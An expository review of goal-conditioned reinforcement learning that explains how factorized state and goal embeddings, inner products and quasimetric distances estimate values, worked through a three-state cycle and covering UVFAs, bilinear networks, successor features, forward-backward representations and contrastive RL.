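# Factorized state and goal embeddings in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

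## Goal-conditioned values, embeddings and distances

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach many goals by having it choose actions based on both its current situation and the goal it is given. The problem goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which presented an algorithm that learned to pursue goals that change over time. Some later agents turn the situation and the goal into two separate lists of numbers, then use an inner product or a distance between the lists to estimate how well placed the agent is to reach the goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) presented a neural network of this kind, and researchers have since changed how such networks are trained and how the two lists are combined.

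### States, actions and goals

At each time step the agent is in a state s, such as a cell of a maze or the positions and speeds of a robot arm and the objects around it. It takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The agent also receives a reward at each step. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 1/8. Practical systems give distant rewards much more weight by setting γ to 0.99 or more.

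In most of what follows, a goal g is a target state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) also lets a goal be a yes-or-no condition on states, which can specify where a box should end up without specifying the position of the robot arm. In both cases each goal has its own reward function, so the value of a state depends on the goal. The goal-conditioned value function V(s,g) is the agent's expected return from state s when its goal is g, and Q(s,a,g) is the expected return if it takes action a first.

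A very small world makes this concrete. It has three states joined in a one-way cycle, A→B→C→A, and the agent can do nothing except move on. The number of steps from each state (row) to each goal (column) is:

| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Going from A to B takes one step and going back takes two. Now suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on first arriving at its goal, and set γ = 0.5. The value of each state for each goal is then γ raised to the number of steps:

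| Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **B** | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

A goal-conditioned agent has to learn the whole table, whereas an agent with one fixed goal needs only one column. In a realistic world, the table is far too large to fill in entry by entry.

### Values as probabilities

Many of the methods reward the agent for being at the goal, which is slightly different from arriving there for the first time. Imagine stopping the agent at a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely: the next step with probability 1 − γ, the step after it with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. The probability of finding the agent in g at that moment is the discounted state occupancy,

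p(g | s,a) = (1 − γ) · [P₁(g) + γP₂(g) + γ²P₃(g) + …],

where Pₖ(g) is the probability that the agent, having taken action a in state s and followed its policy from then on, is in g after k steps.

With the right reward, this probability is a goal-conditioned value. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set the reward at each step to (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is g. The first reward is then (1 − γ)P₁(g). The second depends on which state and action the agent has reached. Averaging the chance of entering g over these possibilities gives P₂(g), because the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the expected second reward is (1 − γ)γP₂(g) after discounting. Later rewards follow the same pattern, so the expected return matches the series above term by term and Q(s,a,g) = p(g | s,a).

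(The proof in their appendix starts the clock at the present state and drops a factor of γ when it shifts the sum by one step. Starting the clock at the next state, as Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, do, makes the equality exact.)

Including the factor 1 − γ in the reward is a convention. *FOCA* (2026) includes it, as do Eysenbach and colleagues. Lawson and colleagues leave it out, which makes their Q larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). In continuous spaces, probability densities replace probabilities because the chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero.

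The identity makes it possible to learn values without computing a reward. Taking a state from a recorded trajectory, drawing a random number of steps from the distribution just described, and looking up the state that many steps later gives a sample from the occupancy. Any technique for estimating probabilities from samples can therefore be used to estimate values.

Some values in the literature reward being at a goal, and others reward only first reaching it. As *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, an agent rewarded for being at the goal should stay there as long as it can, and return quickly if it has to leave. An agent that only needs to arrive could pass through and never return. In the cycle, the agent cannot stay in any state. Counting from the present state, an agent at A has an occupancy of 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B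 and 1/7 for C, which is row A of the value table multiplied by 4/7. The proportions are the same because the agent returns to every state in the cycle equally often. They can differ in other environments, where a goal the agent can stay at has a higher occupancy than an equally distant one it has to leave. *GCHR* (2025) removes the difference between the two kinds of value by assuming that an agent stays at its goal once it gets there. For a goal d steps away, again counting from the present state, the occupancy is then (1 − γ)(γᵈ + γᵈ⁺¹ + …) = γᵈ.

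### Learning from trajectories

Many of these agents have an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy network, which maps a state and a goal to an action. The critic is the value network, which scores that action. Training fits the critic to the agent's experience and adjusts the actor towards actions with higher scores.

The critic can learn from what happened later in the same trajectory (Monte Carlo learning) or from its own estimate at the next state (temporal-difference learning). Temporal-difference learning can carry information from one trajectory to another. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, a good estimate at B improves the estimate at A, and the agent may learn to go from A to C even though no trajectory covers the whole route. Combining trajectories this way is called stitching.

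Both approaches need some successes to learn from, and successes are rare when goals are distant. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a random target pattern, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will practically never see any reward except −1. Their standard learner, a deep Q-network, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

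Hindsight relabelling stores the trajectory of a failed attempt a second time, as if the pattern it ended on had been the goal. The agent can then learn how to reach that pattern, even though it failed to reach the original target. With relabelling, the same learner handled rows of up to 50 bits. The method is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. It requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

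Relabelling matters even more in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment. The data may come from many unknown policies with unknown aims, and relabelling supplies the goals. However, if the critic overestimates the value of an action that is absent from the dataset, the agent cannot correct the error by trying that action.

### Two embeddings and an inner product

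An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a learned network (an encoder) produces from an input. φ(s) or φ(s,a) denotes the embedding of the state or of the state with an action, and ψ(g) denotes the embedding of the goal. The inner product φ(s)·ψ(g) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A factorized critic computes the two embeddings separately and combines them only at the end, using an inner product or a distance. A monolithic critic joins the state and goal into a single input and passes it through one network. *Universal Value Function Approximators* illustrates both designs, and *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) swaps one for the other in an otherwise unchanged agent to test how much the choice matters.

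The monolithic network is more flexible because state and goal can interact at every layer, but the factorized one takes less computation when there are many pairs to score. Scoring a thousand states against a thousand goals takes two thousand passes through the encoders, instead of a million through a monolithic network. Eysenbach and colleagues use this to score every state in a training batch against every goal in it.

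Factorizing also restricts what the critic can express. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the embeddings have n entries, the table of all their inner products has rank n at most. The value table of the cycle has rank 3, so no pair of two-entry embeddings can reproduce it exactly. In a world with a million states, embeddings of 64 entries (the length Eysenbach and colleagues used in most of their experiments) limit the table of inner products to rank 64. Using embeddings this short assumes that the values for different goals have a lot in common. If they do, what the critic learns about some goals carries over to others.

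Embeddings with three entries can represent the cycle's values exactly in many ways. One is to let φ(s) be the state's row of the value table, so that φ(A) = (1, 0.5, 0.25), and to let ψ(g) be a one-hot label, so that ψ(B) = (0, 1, 0). The inner product is 0.5, the correct value, and the goal embedding only selects a column. Another is to make the state embedding the label, φ(A) = (1, 0, 0), and the goal embedding the column, ψ(B) = (0.5, 1, 0.25). The inner product is still 0.5, but the goal embedding now contains every state's value for reaching B. The two versions agree on all nine state-goal pairs, so a critic can have exactly the right values whether its goal embedding contains a great deal of information or almost none.

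A factorized critic can also be used with an actor that isn't factorized. In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the actor takes the state and goal themselves as input, rather than ψ(g), so the critic's embeddings affect its behaviour only through training.

### Distances with a direction

The other way to combine two embeddings is to measure the distance between them. A metric is a distance that is zero from a point to itself, positive between different points, and the same in both directions (symmetry). It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g), so a detour through w never makes the trip shorter. *NFTR* (2026) defines a quasimetric as a distance with all of these properties except symmetry. Travel times in a city with one-way streets form a quasimetric, and so does the table of steps for the cycle, where d(A,B) = 1 and d(B,A) = 2.

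The triangle inequality follows from the definition of such step counts. *A space of goals* (2021) gives the argument. If every step has a negative reward, the negative of the optimal value is the length of the shortest route. The shortest route from s to w followed by the shortest route from w to g is a route from s to g, so the shortest route from s to g can't be longer. For values of the form γ^steps, the inequality becomes V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w)·V(w,g). In the cycle, the route from A through B to C gives equality, 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5.

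The inequality holds for optimal behaviour, but *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) notes that the values of an arbitrary policy may break it. Suppose the agent in the cycle could also wait, and that it waits ten steps at A whenever its goal is C but leaves at once when its goal is B. It then takes twelve steps to get from A to C, although it gets from A to B and from B to C in one step each.

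An inner product can represent distances that differ by direction because state and goal have separate encoders, but it does not enforce the triangle inequality. Euclidean distance within a single embedding space satisfies the inequality, but it is always the same in both directions.

### What counts as a new goal

Claims that an agent "generalizes to new goals" can mean three different things.

The mildest case is an unseen state-goal pair, where the agent has met both the state and the goal but never in the same trajectory. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) equate stitching with success on such pairs, and find that methods that only imitate relabelled trajectories do not achieve it. Relabelling alone cannot supply these pairs, because it only matches a state with something that came later in the same trajectory. Lawson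 and colleagues trained an imitating policy on maze trajectories of up to four cells and tested it on longer trips. With ordinary relabelled goals, it succeeded in 31% of attempts on average over four mazes, and in none in the largest. When a generative model added goals that the agent could reach only by combining trajectories, the average rose to 79%. Their policy has no factorized critic, so the gain shows the effect of adding the missing pairs and is not evidence about embeddings.

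An unseen goal state is a harder case. Such a state was never used as a goal in training, or never occurred in the data. Schaul and colleagues mean this case when they report success on "previously unseen goals". The goal encoder has to produce a useful vector for a new input, which it can do only if the new goal resembles training goals in some way the encoder has learned.

In the last meaning, the goal is farther away than any in training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study this case in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and state the limits of their theorem. It assumes a policy that is already optimal for nearby goals everywhere in the state space, and it covers distant pairs of familiar states but not states the agent has never seen.

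Suppose the data from the cycle contain two trajectories, A→B and B→C→A. The pair (A,C) is unseen, but the data already include a distance of two steps, from B to A. If the data contain only single steps, (A,C) is both unseen and farther apart than any pair in training. If C never appears, the agent has no experience from which to fill in column C.

Work on these agents raises two questions. The first is how the geometry of the embeddings (an inner product of limited rank or a distance that obeys the triangle inequality) helps an agent reach goals that are new in each of these senses. The second is whether ψ(g) represents a goal, in that it stands for an outcome within the agent and steers behaviour towards that outcome, or is only an input that selects among values the network has already learned.

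## Universal value function approximators

The Horde architecture (2011) learns values for many goals by running many learners, called demons, in parallel. Each demon estimates the value function of a single goal, and all of them train on the same stream of experience. Unless the demons share parameters, what one learns about its goal doesn't help the others. Schaul and colleagues argued that this wastes information, because goals often have as much structure as states. For example, if two goals are neighbouring cells in a maze, the value of a given state is usually similar for both. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a single network that takes the goal as an input and estimates V(s,g) or Q(s,a,g) for all goals, including those that no demon has learned.

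The simplest UVFA is a monolithic critic, which the paper calls the concatenated architecture. The alternative is a two-stream network, a factorized critic in which a simple function h (usually the inner product) combines φ(s) and ψ(g) into a value. Goals are often states themselves, so the encoders can share their first layers. Features learned from visiting states, such as which room a cell belongs to, are then available for goals too. The two encoders can also be the same network, φ = ψ, but a symmetric h then makes the value of s for goal g equal to the value of g for goal s, even though the true values can differ, as they do in the one-way cycle.

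### Factoring the table of values

End-to-end training of a two-stream network adjusts both encoders until the inner product of their outputs matches the known values. Each encoder's correction depends on the other's current output, and early in training both outputs are poor. Schaul and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting training into two stages.

Training starts with a table that has one row for each observed state and one column for each training goal. A factorization algorithm finds a short vector for each row and column so that the inner products of row and column vectors approximate the table's entries. This stage doesn't use the features of the states or goals. The second stage uses ordinary regression to train φ to predict each row vector from the state's features and ψ to predict each column vector from the goal's features. If needed, a final round of end-to-end training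 adjusts both encoders together.

The number of entries in the vectors, n, limits how closely the factorization can fit the table. The singular value decomposition writes any table as a sum of rank-one tables, each with a size called its singular value, and keeping the n largest gives the closest possible fit of rank n in squared error. The singular values of the cycle's value table are 1.75, 0.66 and 0.66. Every row and column of that table adds up to 1.75, so its largest rank-one piece has 1.75/3 ≈ 0.58 in every cell. At n = 1, the factorization therefore assigns about 0.76 to every state and every goal (0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58), and regression would train the goal encoder to output 0.76 whatever the goal. This fit accounts for 78% of the table's sum of squares, but an agent using it could not tell one goal from another.

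At n = 2 there are many equally good fits, because the two remaining singular values are tied. This is one of them:

| Rank-two fit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| **B** | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

State C now has exactly the right values, but A and B have become indistinguishable. For goal A, the fit also gives B a higher value (0.625) than C (0.5), although C is one step away from A and B is two. Only n = 3 fixes this. The cycle is a hard case for a small n because no two of its goals have similar columns. A maze has many goals with similar columns, so a small n can approximate its values much better.

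The two-stage method was about ten times faster than end-to-end training on Lava World, a grid of rooms with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. In their conference slides, Schaul and colleagues reported a speed-up of 10 to 100 times. The comparison leaves out the computation needed for the factorization, which was orders of magnitude less than for the regression. It also assumes that the table of values is already available, and producing that table is most of the work in a real reinforcement learning problem.

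### New pairs and new goals

Most of the experiments in the 2015 paper are therefore supervised. The network receives correct values for some state-goal pairs and has to predict the rest. Schaul and colleagues measured the squared error of the predictions and the "policy quality", the average return of an agent that acts on the predicted values, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

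In a maze of four rooms, the policy reached optimal quality at a low rank, while the squared error kept falling as the rank increased. This makes sense because an agent chooses mainly by comparing the values of the available actions, so an error that raises them all by the same amount does no harm. At rank 3, one entry of the embeddings appeared to separate the middle of a room from its corners, and the other two together appeared to encode which room a cell was in.

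The same algebra can fill in missing table entries. If the column vectors are known and have n entries, a state's values for n suitably different goals determine its row vector, which gives the state's value for every other goal. Schaul and colleagues tested this at rank 7 by deleting up to 80% of the table. Policy quality declined gradually as they deleted more entries. This is generalization to unseen state-goal pairs, but under favourable conditions, because the remaining entries were correct optimal values, which an agent learning from its own trajectories does not start with.

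One-hot labels don't help with unseen goal states, because a new label has nothing in common with the old ones. Schaul and colleagues instead represented the states of a one-room Lava World as pixel grids, and each goal as a picture of the desired grid. They trained on a random half of the possible goals, again at rank 7, which was enough for a policy quality of about 90% on those goals. On the other half, the network reached what they call "a useful level of quality". This tests interpolation, since a random split leaves most test goals close to some training goal.

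In a harder version of the task, all the training goals came from three rooms of the four-room maze and all the test goals from the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24% (± 8 points), about a quarter of the way from random to optimal behaviour. Even this depended on the fourth room's states having appeared in training, though never as goals, and on the encoders sharing their first layers, so that ψ could reuse some of what φ had learned about that room. The result shows that a goal encoder can extrapolate a little in this way, but not that the method is reliable.

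Correct values aren't available in a real learning problem, so Schaul and colleagues next used estimates from Horde. Twelve demons each learned one goal in a three-room Lava World, and their estimates filled the table used to train a UVFA with six-entry embeddings. Its mean squared error was 0.6 on the twelve training goals and 0.4 on 25 goals that had no demon. Values in this set-up lie between 0 and 1, and guessing 0.5 everywhere would give an error of at most 0.25, so the reported errors are presumably on some other scale. This makes them hard to interpret, but they suggest that the new goals were no harder for the network than the training goals, although Schaul and colleagues also report signs of overfitting as training went on.

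The largest test used the Atari game Ms Pacman. Each pellet on the screen was a goal, given to the network as a pair of coordinates. From the screen image, 150 demons learned to reach the pellets. Schaul and colleagues built a UVFA from 29 of these demons and compared its predictions for five other pellets with the values learned by those pellets' own demons. The two sets of value maps look alike, but they report no numerical measure of the similarity.

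A UVFA can also do without demons and learn from its own estimates, through temporal-difference updates. This tended to be unstable with an inner product. Schaul and colleagues stabilized it by using a distance:

V(s,g) = γ^‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector (in the experiment, φ took the action as well). This expression always lies between 0 and 1, as the true values do, so the estimates cannot run away. In a two-room Lava World, after 10,000 updates, policy quality stayed below 100%, but the network generalized well as long as it trained on at least about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs.

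The distance form cannot fit the cycle, however many entries the embeddings have. If values equal γ^steps, the distance between φ(s) and ψ(g) must equal the number of steps from s to g. That number is zero when the state is the goal, so φ(A) = ψ(A), and likewise for B and C. Since both encoders give each state the same embedding, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, but the true distances are one and two. An inner product fits the cycle exactly with three entries.

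In the 2015 paper, Schaul and colleagues also plotted the state vectors and goal vectors from a one-room Lava World. They plotted each set in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. In both plots, the points reproduce the room's layout, a loop with dead ends. This shows that ψ(g) is not an arbitrary label for each goal, because then all the goal vectors would be equally far apart and the plot would have no such shape.

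It is less clear that the t-SNE plots show a map inside the network. Goals that are close together have similar columns in the value table, and a good low-rank factorization gives similar columns similar vectors, so some trace of the layout would appear in the embeddings of almost any maze. t-SNE also doesn't preserve long distances, so the plots cannot show whether the distance between two vectors measures travel time. They also don't show how changing ψ(g) would affect the agent's actions.

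### Adding the state to the goal encoder

By 2022, most goal-conditioned agents used monolithic critics. In *Bilinear Value Networks*, Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022) argued that the inner product of φ(s,a) and ψ(g) was too restrictive in complex environments. The goal vector ψ(g) is the same wherever the agent is. If this vector encodes a direction to travel, that direction is the same on both sides of an obstacle, and φ(s,a) has to make up the difference. It can do so if the embeddings have enough dimensions, as the cycle example shows, but practical embeddings have few.

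Their bilinear value network gives the state to both encoders:

Q(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s,g).

The bilinear network computes the value as f(s,a)·φ(s,g), where f is meant to describe what happens next if the agent takes action a in state s, and φ is meant to describe where the agent should go next from s to reach goal g. Suppose the agent has tried a in s while pursuing another goal, and a different action in s while pursuing g. A monolithic critic has never been trained on s, a and g together, but the bilinear network has already trained f on (s,a) and φ on (s,g).

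Bilinear value networks give up much of the separation between state and goal. In the 2015 design, the whole table, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each goal, has rank at most n. In a bilinear value network, this limit applies only within each state, to the table of actions against goals. With four discrete actions, the limit would have no effect. φ(s,a) could be a one-hot label for the action and ψ(s,g) a list of the four action values, which is equivalent to a monolithic network with four outputs. Hong and colleagues worked with robots whose actions are continuous, so their 16-entry vectors still restricted how values could vary across actions. But no vector in the network depends on the goal alone, and scoring many states against many goals takes more computation because ψ needs a separate pass for every state-goal pair.

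Hong and colleagues trained all their agents with the same actor-critic algorithm and hindsight relabelling, and gave the networks similar numbers of parameters. The bilinear network learned from less data than the alternatives on six of eight tasks with a simulated robot hand, and matched them on the other two. On eight tasks with a robot arm, it did better on four according to the paper's text, or five according to a figure caption, and about the same on the rest.

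To test agents on new goals, they split the arm's goal space in two ways, training on goals to the left and testing on goals to the right, or training near the centre and testing farther out. They switched off hindsight relabelling during the first phase because it could have turned an accidental visit to the test region into a training goal. The agents then continued training on the new goals, so the experiment measures how fast an agent adapts, not whether it succeeds on a new goal without further training. Schaul and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2015, when a UVFA trained on other goals needed about 1,000 samples to do well on new ones and an untrained network needed about 100,000.

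The bilinear network adapted better than the monolithic one on every task in both splits, although the two did not always start with similar success rates. After training on the left-hand goals, the monolithic agent succeeded in 81% of attempts at sliding an object to a target, and the bilinear agent in 48%. In the pick-and-place task with left-hand goals, the bilinear agent started ahead, at 59% against 50%. The sliding result is more impressive because the bilinear agent overtook an agent that had started well ahead of it.

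If φ(s,a) contained only the robot's local dynamics, it would not need to change for a new set of goals. Hong and colleagues tested this by freezing φ and adapting only ψ. The frozen version still outperformed the monolithic critic, but its performance levelled off well below that of the full network. So φ had encoded something about the training goals, and the network had only partly separated local dynamics from goal information. One reason they suggest is that the inner product does not determine how the two are divided, since doubling φ and halving ψ leaves every value unchanged.

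Their other comparisons suggest the choice of inputs mattered more than the inner product. Replacing the inner product with a Euclidean distance made little difference to the final result, and even three-entry vectors beat the monolithic critic. On these robot tasks, three other groupings of the inputs did worse: φ(s,a)·ψ(a,g), φ(s,a,g)·ψ(g) and the most separated version, φ(s,a)·ψ(g).

### From goal states to arbitrary rewards

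A goal state defines a simple reward function that gives reward in that state and nowhere else. Factorized values can also handle other reward functions because, for a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of rewards. Doubling a reward therefore doubles its contribution to the return, and adding two reward functions adds their values.

Suppose that x(s,a,s′) is a list of features of each step, such as whether the agent has just picked up a ball or a hat, and that the reward is x·w, where w gives the price of each feature. The successor features of a policy are the discounted sums of x that the agent expects to collect by following it. Writing them as φ(s,a), the value is

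Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w.

The reward weights w are not part of φ, so an agent that knows a policy's successor features can evaluate that policy under any new weights without further learning. In the cycle, suppose the features are one-hot labels for the three states. The successor features at A are then the occupancies (4/7, 2/7 and 1/7), up to a constant factor. If the reward is 1 at B and −1 at C, the value of A is 2/7 − 1/7 = 1/7, up to the same factor. If only B has a reward, w is B's label (0, 1, 0), which selects one entry of φ.

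This values a policy that the agent already has, but a new reward usually calls for a new policy. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, therefore trained a network φ(s,a,z) in which z is the price list that the policy was made for, so that

Q(s,a,w,z) = φ(s,a,z)·w

is the value, at prices w, of a policy designed for prices z. Setting z = w gives a UVFA. An agent can also evaluate several policies at the new prices and take the action with the highest value among them all, a procedure called generalized policy improvement.

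Borsa and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. In each of the four training tasks, only one type of object earned a reward. The test tasks combined the types and sometimes used negative rewards, which the agent had never experienced. All the networks transferred well without further learning, and those with the φ·w structure did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. Evaluating the four training policies under the new rewards worked better than using the policy the network produced for those rewards, but the two methods performed almost equally once φ was trained on a wider range of z.

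Someone still has to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that reaching arbitrary goal states would take one feature for each state, which is impossible in a continuous space. Their forward-backward representation learns the features instead. In the notation used here (they write F for φ and B for ψ), the two encoders learn to satisfy

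p(s′ | s,a) ≈ φ(s,a,z)·ψ(s′)·ρ(s′),

where p is the discounted occupancy under policy z and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data found in state s′. To get the value of this policy for a reward r, multiply both sides by r(s′) and add up over all states. Since φ does not depend on s′, it comes out of the sum:

Q(s,a) ≈ φ(s,a,z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)ψ(s′) over the data.

(This includes the factor 1 − γ, which Touati and Ollivier leave out.) The last step is to define policy z as always taking the action with the highest φ(s,a,z)·z. If z = z_r, that expression is the policy's own value for the reward r, so the policy is greedy with respect to its own values, which makes it optimal.

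For a single goal g, z is ψ(g), up to a scale that does not affect the choice of action. Setting z to ψ(g) minus a multiple of ψ(u) sends the agent to g while keeping it away from u. The goal embedding both selects the policy through φ and weights that policy's expected future.

Training needs no rewards. The algorithm draws a recorded step, an unrelated state s′ from the data and a random z. It raises the inner product between a state's φ and ψ embeddings, and pulls φ(s,a,z)·ψ(s′) towards γ times the same quantity at the next step, so that information about s′ propagates backwards along the trajectories. A drawback is that Touati and Ollivier's state encoder also needs the goal as an input, in the form of z, whereas Hong and colleagues gave the state to the goal encoder.

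*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names forward-backward representations and universal successor features as the leading examples of the two approaches behind the best methods for handling new rewards without further training. Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact forward-backward representation exists in a finite world if the vectors have enough entries. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that this requires at least one entry per state-action pair, and that with fewer, the predicted values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. If the vectors are too short, some rewards average out to z_r = 0, and the predicted value is then 0 however large the rewards are. Touati and Ollivier had acknowledged that short vectors lose information, but found that around 100 entries were enough for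 navigation.

Zheng and colleagues also found a problem with the training. φ has to describe the future under policy z, but policy z is defined by φ, so every update to φ changes what it has to describe. They showed that this breaks the usual proof of convergence, which leaves open whether the method converges. In a world with three states and three actions, the method's predicted occupancies were still visibly off after 100,000 training steps.

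Their remedy is to drop z from the state encoder and fit φ(s,a)·ψ(s′) to the occupancies of the policy that collected the data. The agent then takes the action with the highest φ(s,a)·z_r, which amounts to one step of policy improvement and need not be optimal. This restores the 2015 separation between state and goal embeddings, and Eysenbach and colleagues train a critic of the same form with a contrastive loss. In the three-state world, the simplified version's errors fell below one in a million, though its target was easier because its policy never changed. Across ten benchmark domains, it scored on average 24% higher than the original according to the abstract, or 1.4 times as high according to the results section. The largest gain was on a simulated four-legged robot, where the score rose from 246 to 645.

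The simplification made little difference on goal-reaching tasks where the agent receives the state directly rather than as an image. The table gives average scores with standard deviations, and also includes two rival methods, HILP and ICVF, that learn a goal-conditioned distance.

| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step version | HILP | ICVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 25 ± 5 | 30 ± 9 | 34 ± 2 | 23 ± 3 |
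| Ant maze with teleports | 16 ± 8 | 11 ± 6 | 19 ± 6 | 29 ± 3 |
| Moving a cube | 2 ± 1 | 3 ± 2 | 30 ± 8 | 13 ± 2 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 ± 4 | 8 ± 2 | 19 ± 6 | 8 ± 6 |

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the goal tasks are difficult because of how z_r is built. A reward spread over many states makes z_r an average of many vectors ψ(s′), but a reward for one goal state makes it depend on ψ(g) alone, so any error in ψ(g) directly affects the policy.

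## Contrastive reinforcement learning

In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a factorized critic directly on recorded trajectories, without the table of values that the two-stage method needs. The critic receives a state, an action and a second state, and is trained to classify whether the second state came later in the same trajectory or is a random state from the data. "Contrastive" refers to a family of methods, common in work on images and text, that train encoders to give matching inputs similar vectors and mismatched inputs dissimilar ones.

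### Telling true futures from random ones

The agent keeps its trajectories in a buffer. Each training step for the critic goes as follows:

1. Take a state s from the buffer, with the action a that the agent took there.
2. Draw a random delay of zero or more steps, with the weights used for the discounted state occupancy. The state that many steps later in the same trajectory is the true future, g⁺. At γ = 0.99, the delay averages 99 steps.
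3. Get a random future, g⁻, by doing the same from an unrelated state and action.
4. Compute the scores φ(s,a)·ψ(g⁺) and φ(s,a)·ψ(g⁻). The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns each score into an estimated probability that the pair is a true one.
5. Adjust both encoders to increase log σ(φ(s,a)·ψ(g⁺)) + log[1 − σ(φ(s,a)·ψ(g⁻))]. This contrastive loss (with its sign reversed) is best when the true pair gets a probability near 1 and the random pair a probability near 0.

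Because the critic is factorized, random futures require almost no extra computation. In a batch of 256 state-action pairs, the true future of one pair serves as a random future for the other 255.

The actor trains alongside the critic. It takes a state and a random goal from the buffer and proposes an action, and training adjusts the actor to raise φ(s,a)·ψ(g). The agent then collects more experience with the improved actor, and the process repeats. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried giving the actor only goals that came later in the same trajectory. This did consistently worse than random goals, perhaps because goals from the same trajectory are easy to reach.

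### What the best critic computes

Take one state-action pair and one possible future g. In the training data, g turns up as a true future with probability p(g | s,a), the discounted state occupancy, and as a random future with probability p(g), its overall share of the futures in the data. If the critic gives the pair a probability c of being true, the pair contributes

p(g | s,a) · log c + p(g) · log(1 − c)

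to the objective. The best c is where the derivative is zero, which means p(g | s,a)/c = p(g)/(1 − c), or c/(1 − c) = p(g | s,a)/p(g). The sigmoid has the property that c/(1 − c) = eᶠ when c = σ(f), so the best score is

f*(s,a,g) = log [p(g | s,a) / p(g)].

The occupancy p(g | s,a) is the goal-conditioned value Q(s,a,g), so a perfect critic's score is log Q(s,a,g) − log p(g). The derivation assumes unlimited data and encoders flexible enough to give each pairing of (s,a) with g its optimal score.

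In the one-way cycle with γ = 0.5, the agent visits the three states equally often, so p(g) is 1/3 for each. The table starts from the occupancies for an agent at A, including the current step.

| Goal, from A | Occupancy | Ratio to 1/3 | Best score | Probability of a true pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (0 steps) | 4/7 | 12/7 | 0.54 | 63% |
| **B** (1 step) | 2/7 | 6/7 | −0.15 | 46% |
| **C** (2 steps) | 1/7 | 3/7 | −0.85 | 30% |

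Each extra step halves the ratio, so the score falls by log 2 ≈ 0.69. With a general γ it would fall by log(1/γ) per step. The score in this world is a constant minus a multiple of the number of steps to the goal, even though the critic is not given distances in training.

Counting the present step makes no difference to the choice of action, because the agent's present state is the same whatever it does next. Nor does p(g). For two actions a and b in the same state,

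f*(s,a,g) − f*(s,b,g) = log p(g | s,a) − log p(g | s,b),

and the p(g) terms cancel. The actor can therefore use the score without anyone estimating how common each goal is, which would be difficult if goals were images. The practical version adds another harmless constant. Random pairs outnumber true ones by 255 to 1 in a batch of 256, which lowers every best score by log 255 ≈ 5.5. Eysenbach and colleagues tried weighting the two kinds of pair equally and found no effect.

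An agent could not use these scores to pick the nearest of several goals, because they also depend on how common each goal is in the data. If two goals both have an occupancy of 0.1 from the present state, but one makes up 1% of the data and the other 20%, their ratios are 10 and 0.5. The rarer goal scores much higher, although both are equally easy to reach.

The logarithm also changes what short embeddings can express. The number of entries in the embeddings limits the rank of the table of scores, but the table of values, which are exponentials of the scores, can have a much higher rank. Suppose an agent wanders over a large flat grid so that its occupancy of g from s is proportional to exp(−‖s − g‖²). The score −‖s − g‖² is the inner product of two vectors with four entries each, (2s₁, 2s₂, −‖s‖², 1) and (g₁, g₂, 1, −‖g‖²). The table of occupancies has full rank, so a critic whose inner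 product gives the occupancy itself would need embeddings with as many entries as the grid has cells.

### Whose future the critic predicts

The buffer contains trajectories the agent followed while pursuing many different goals. The critic's input doesn't include which goal the agent was pursuing, so p(g | s,a) is the chance of ending up in g after taking action a in state s, averaged over those goals. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this is the value of the average policy that collected the data, not of the policy conditioned on g.

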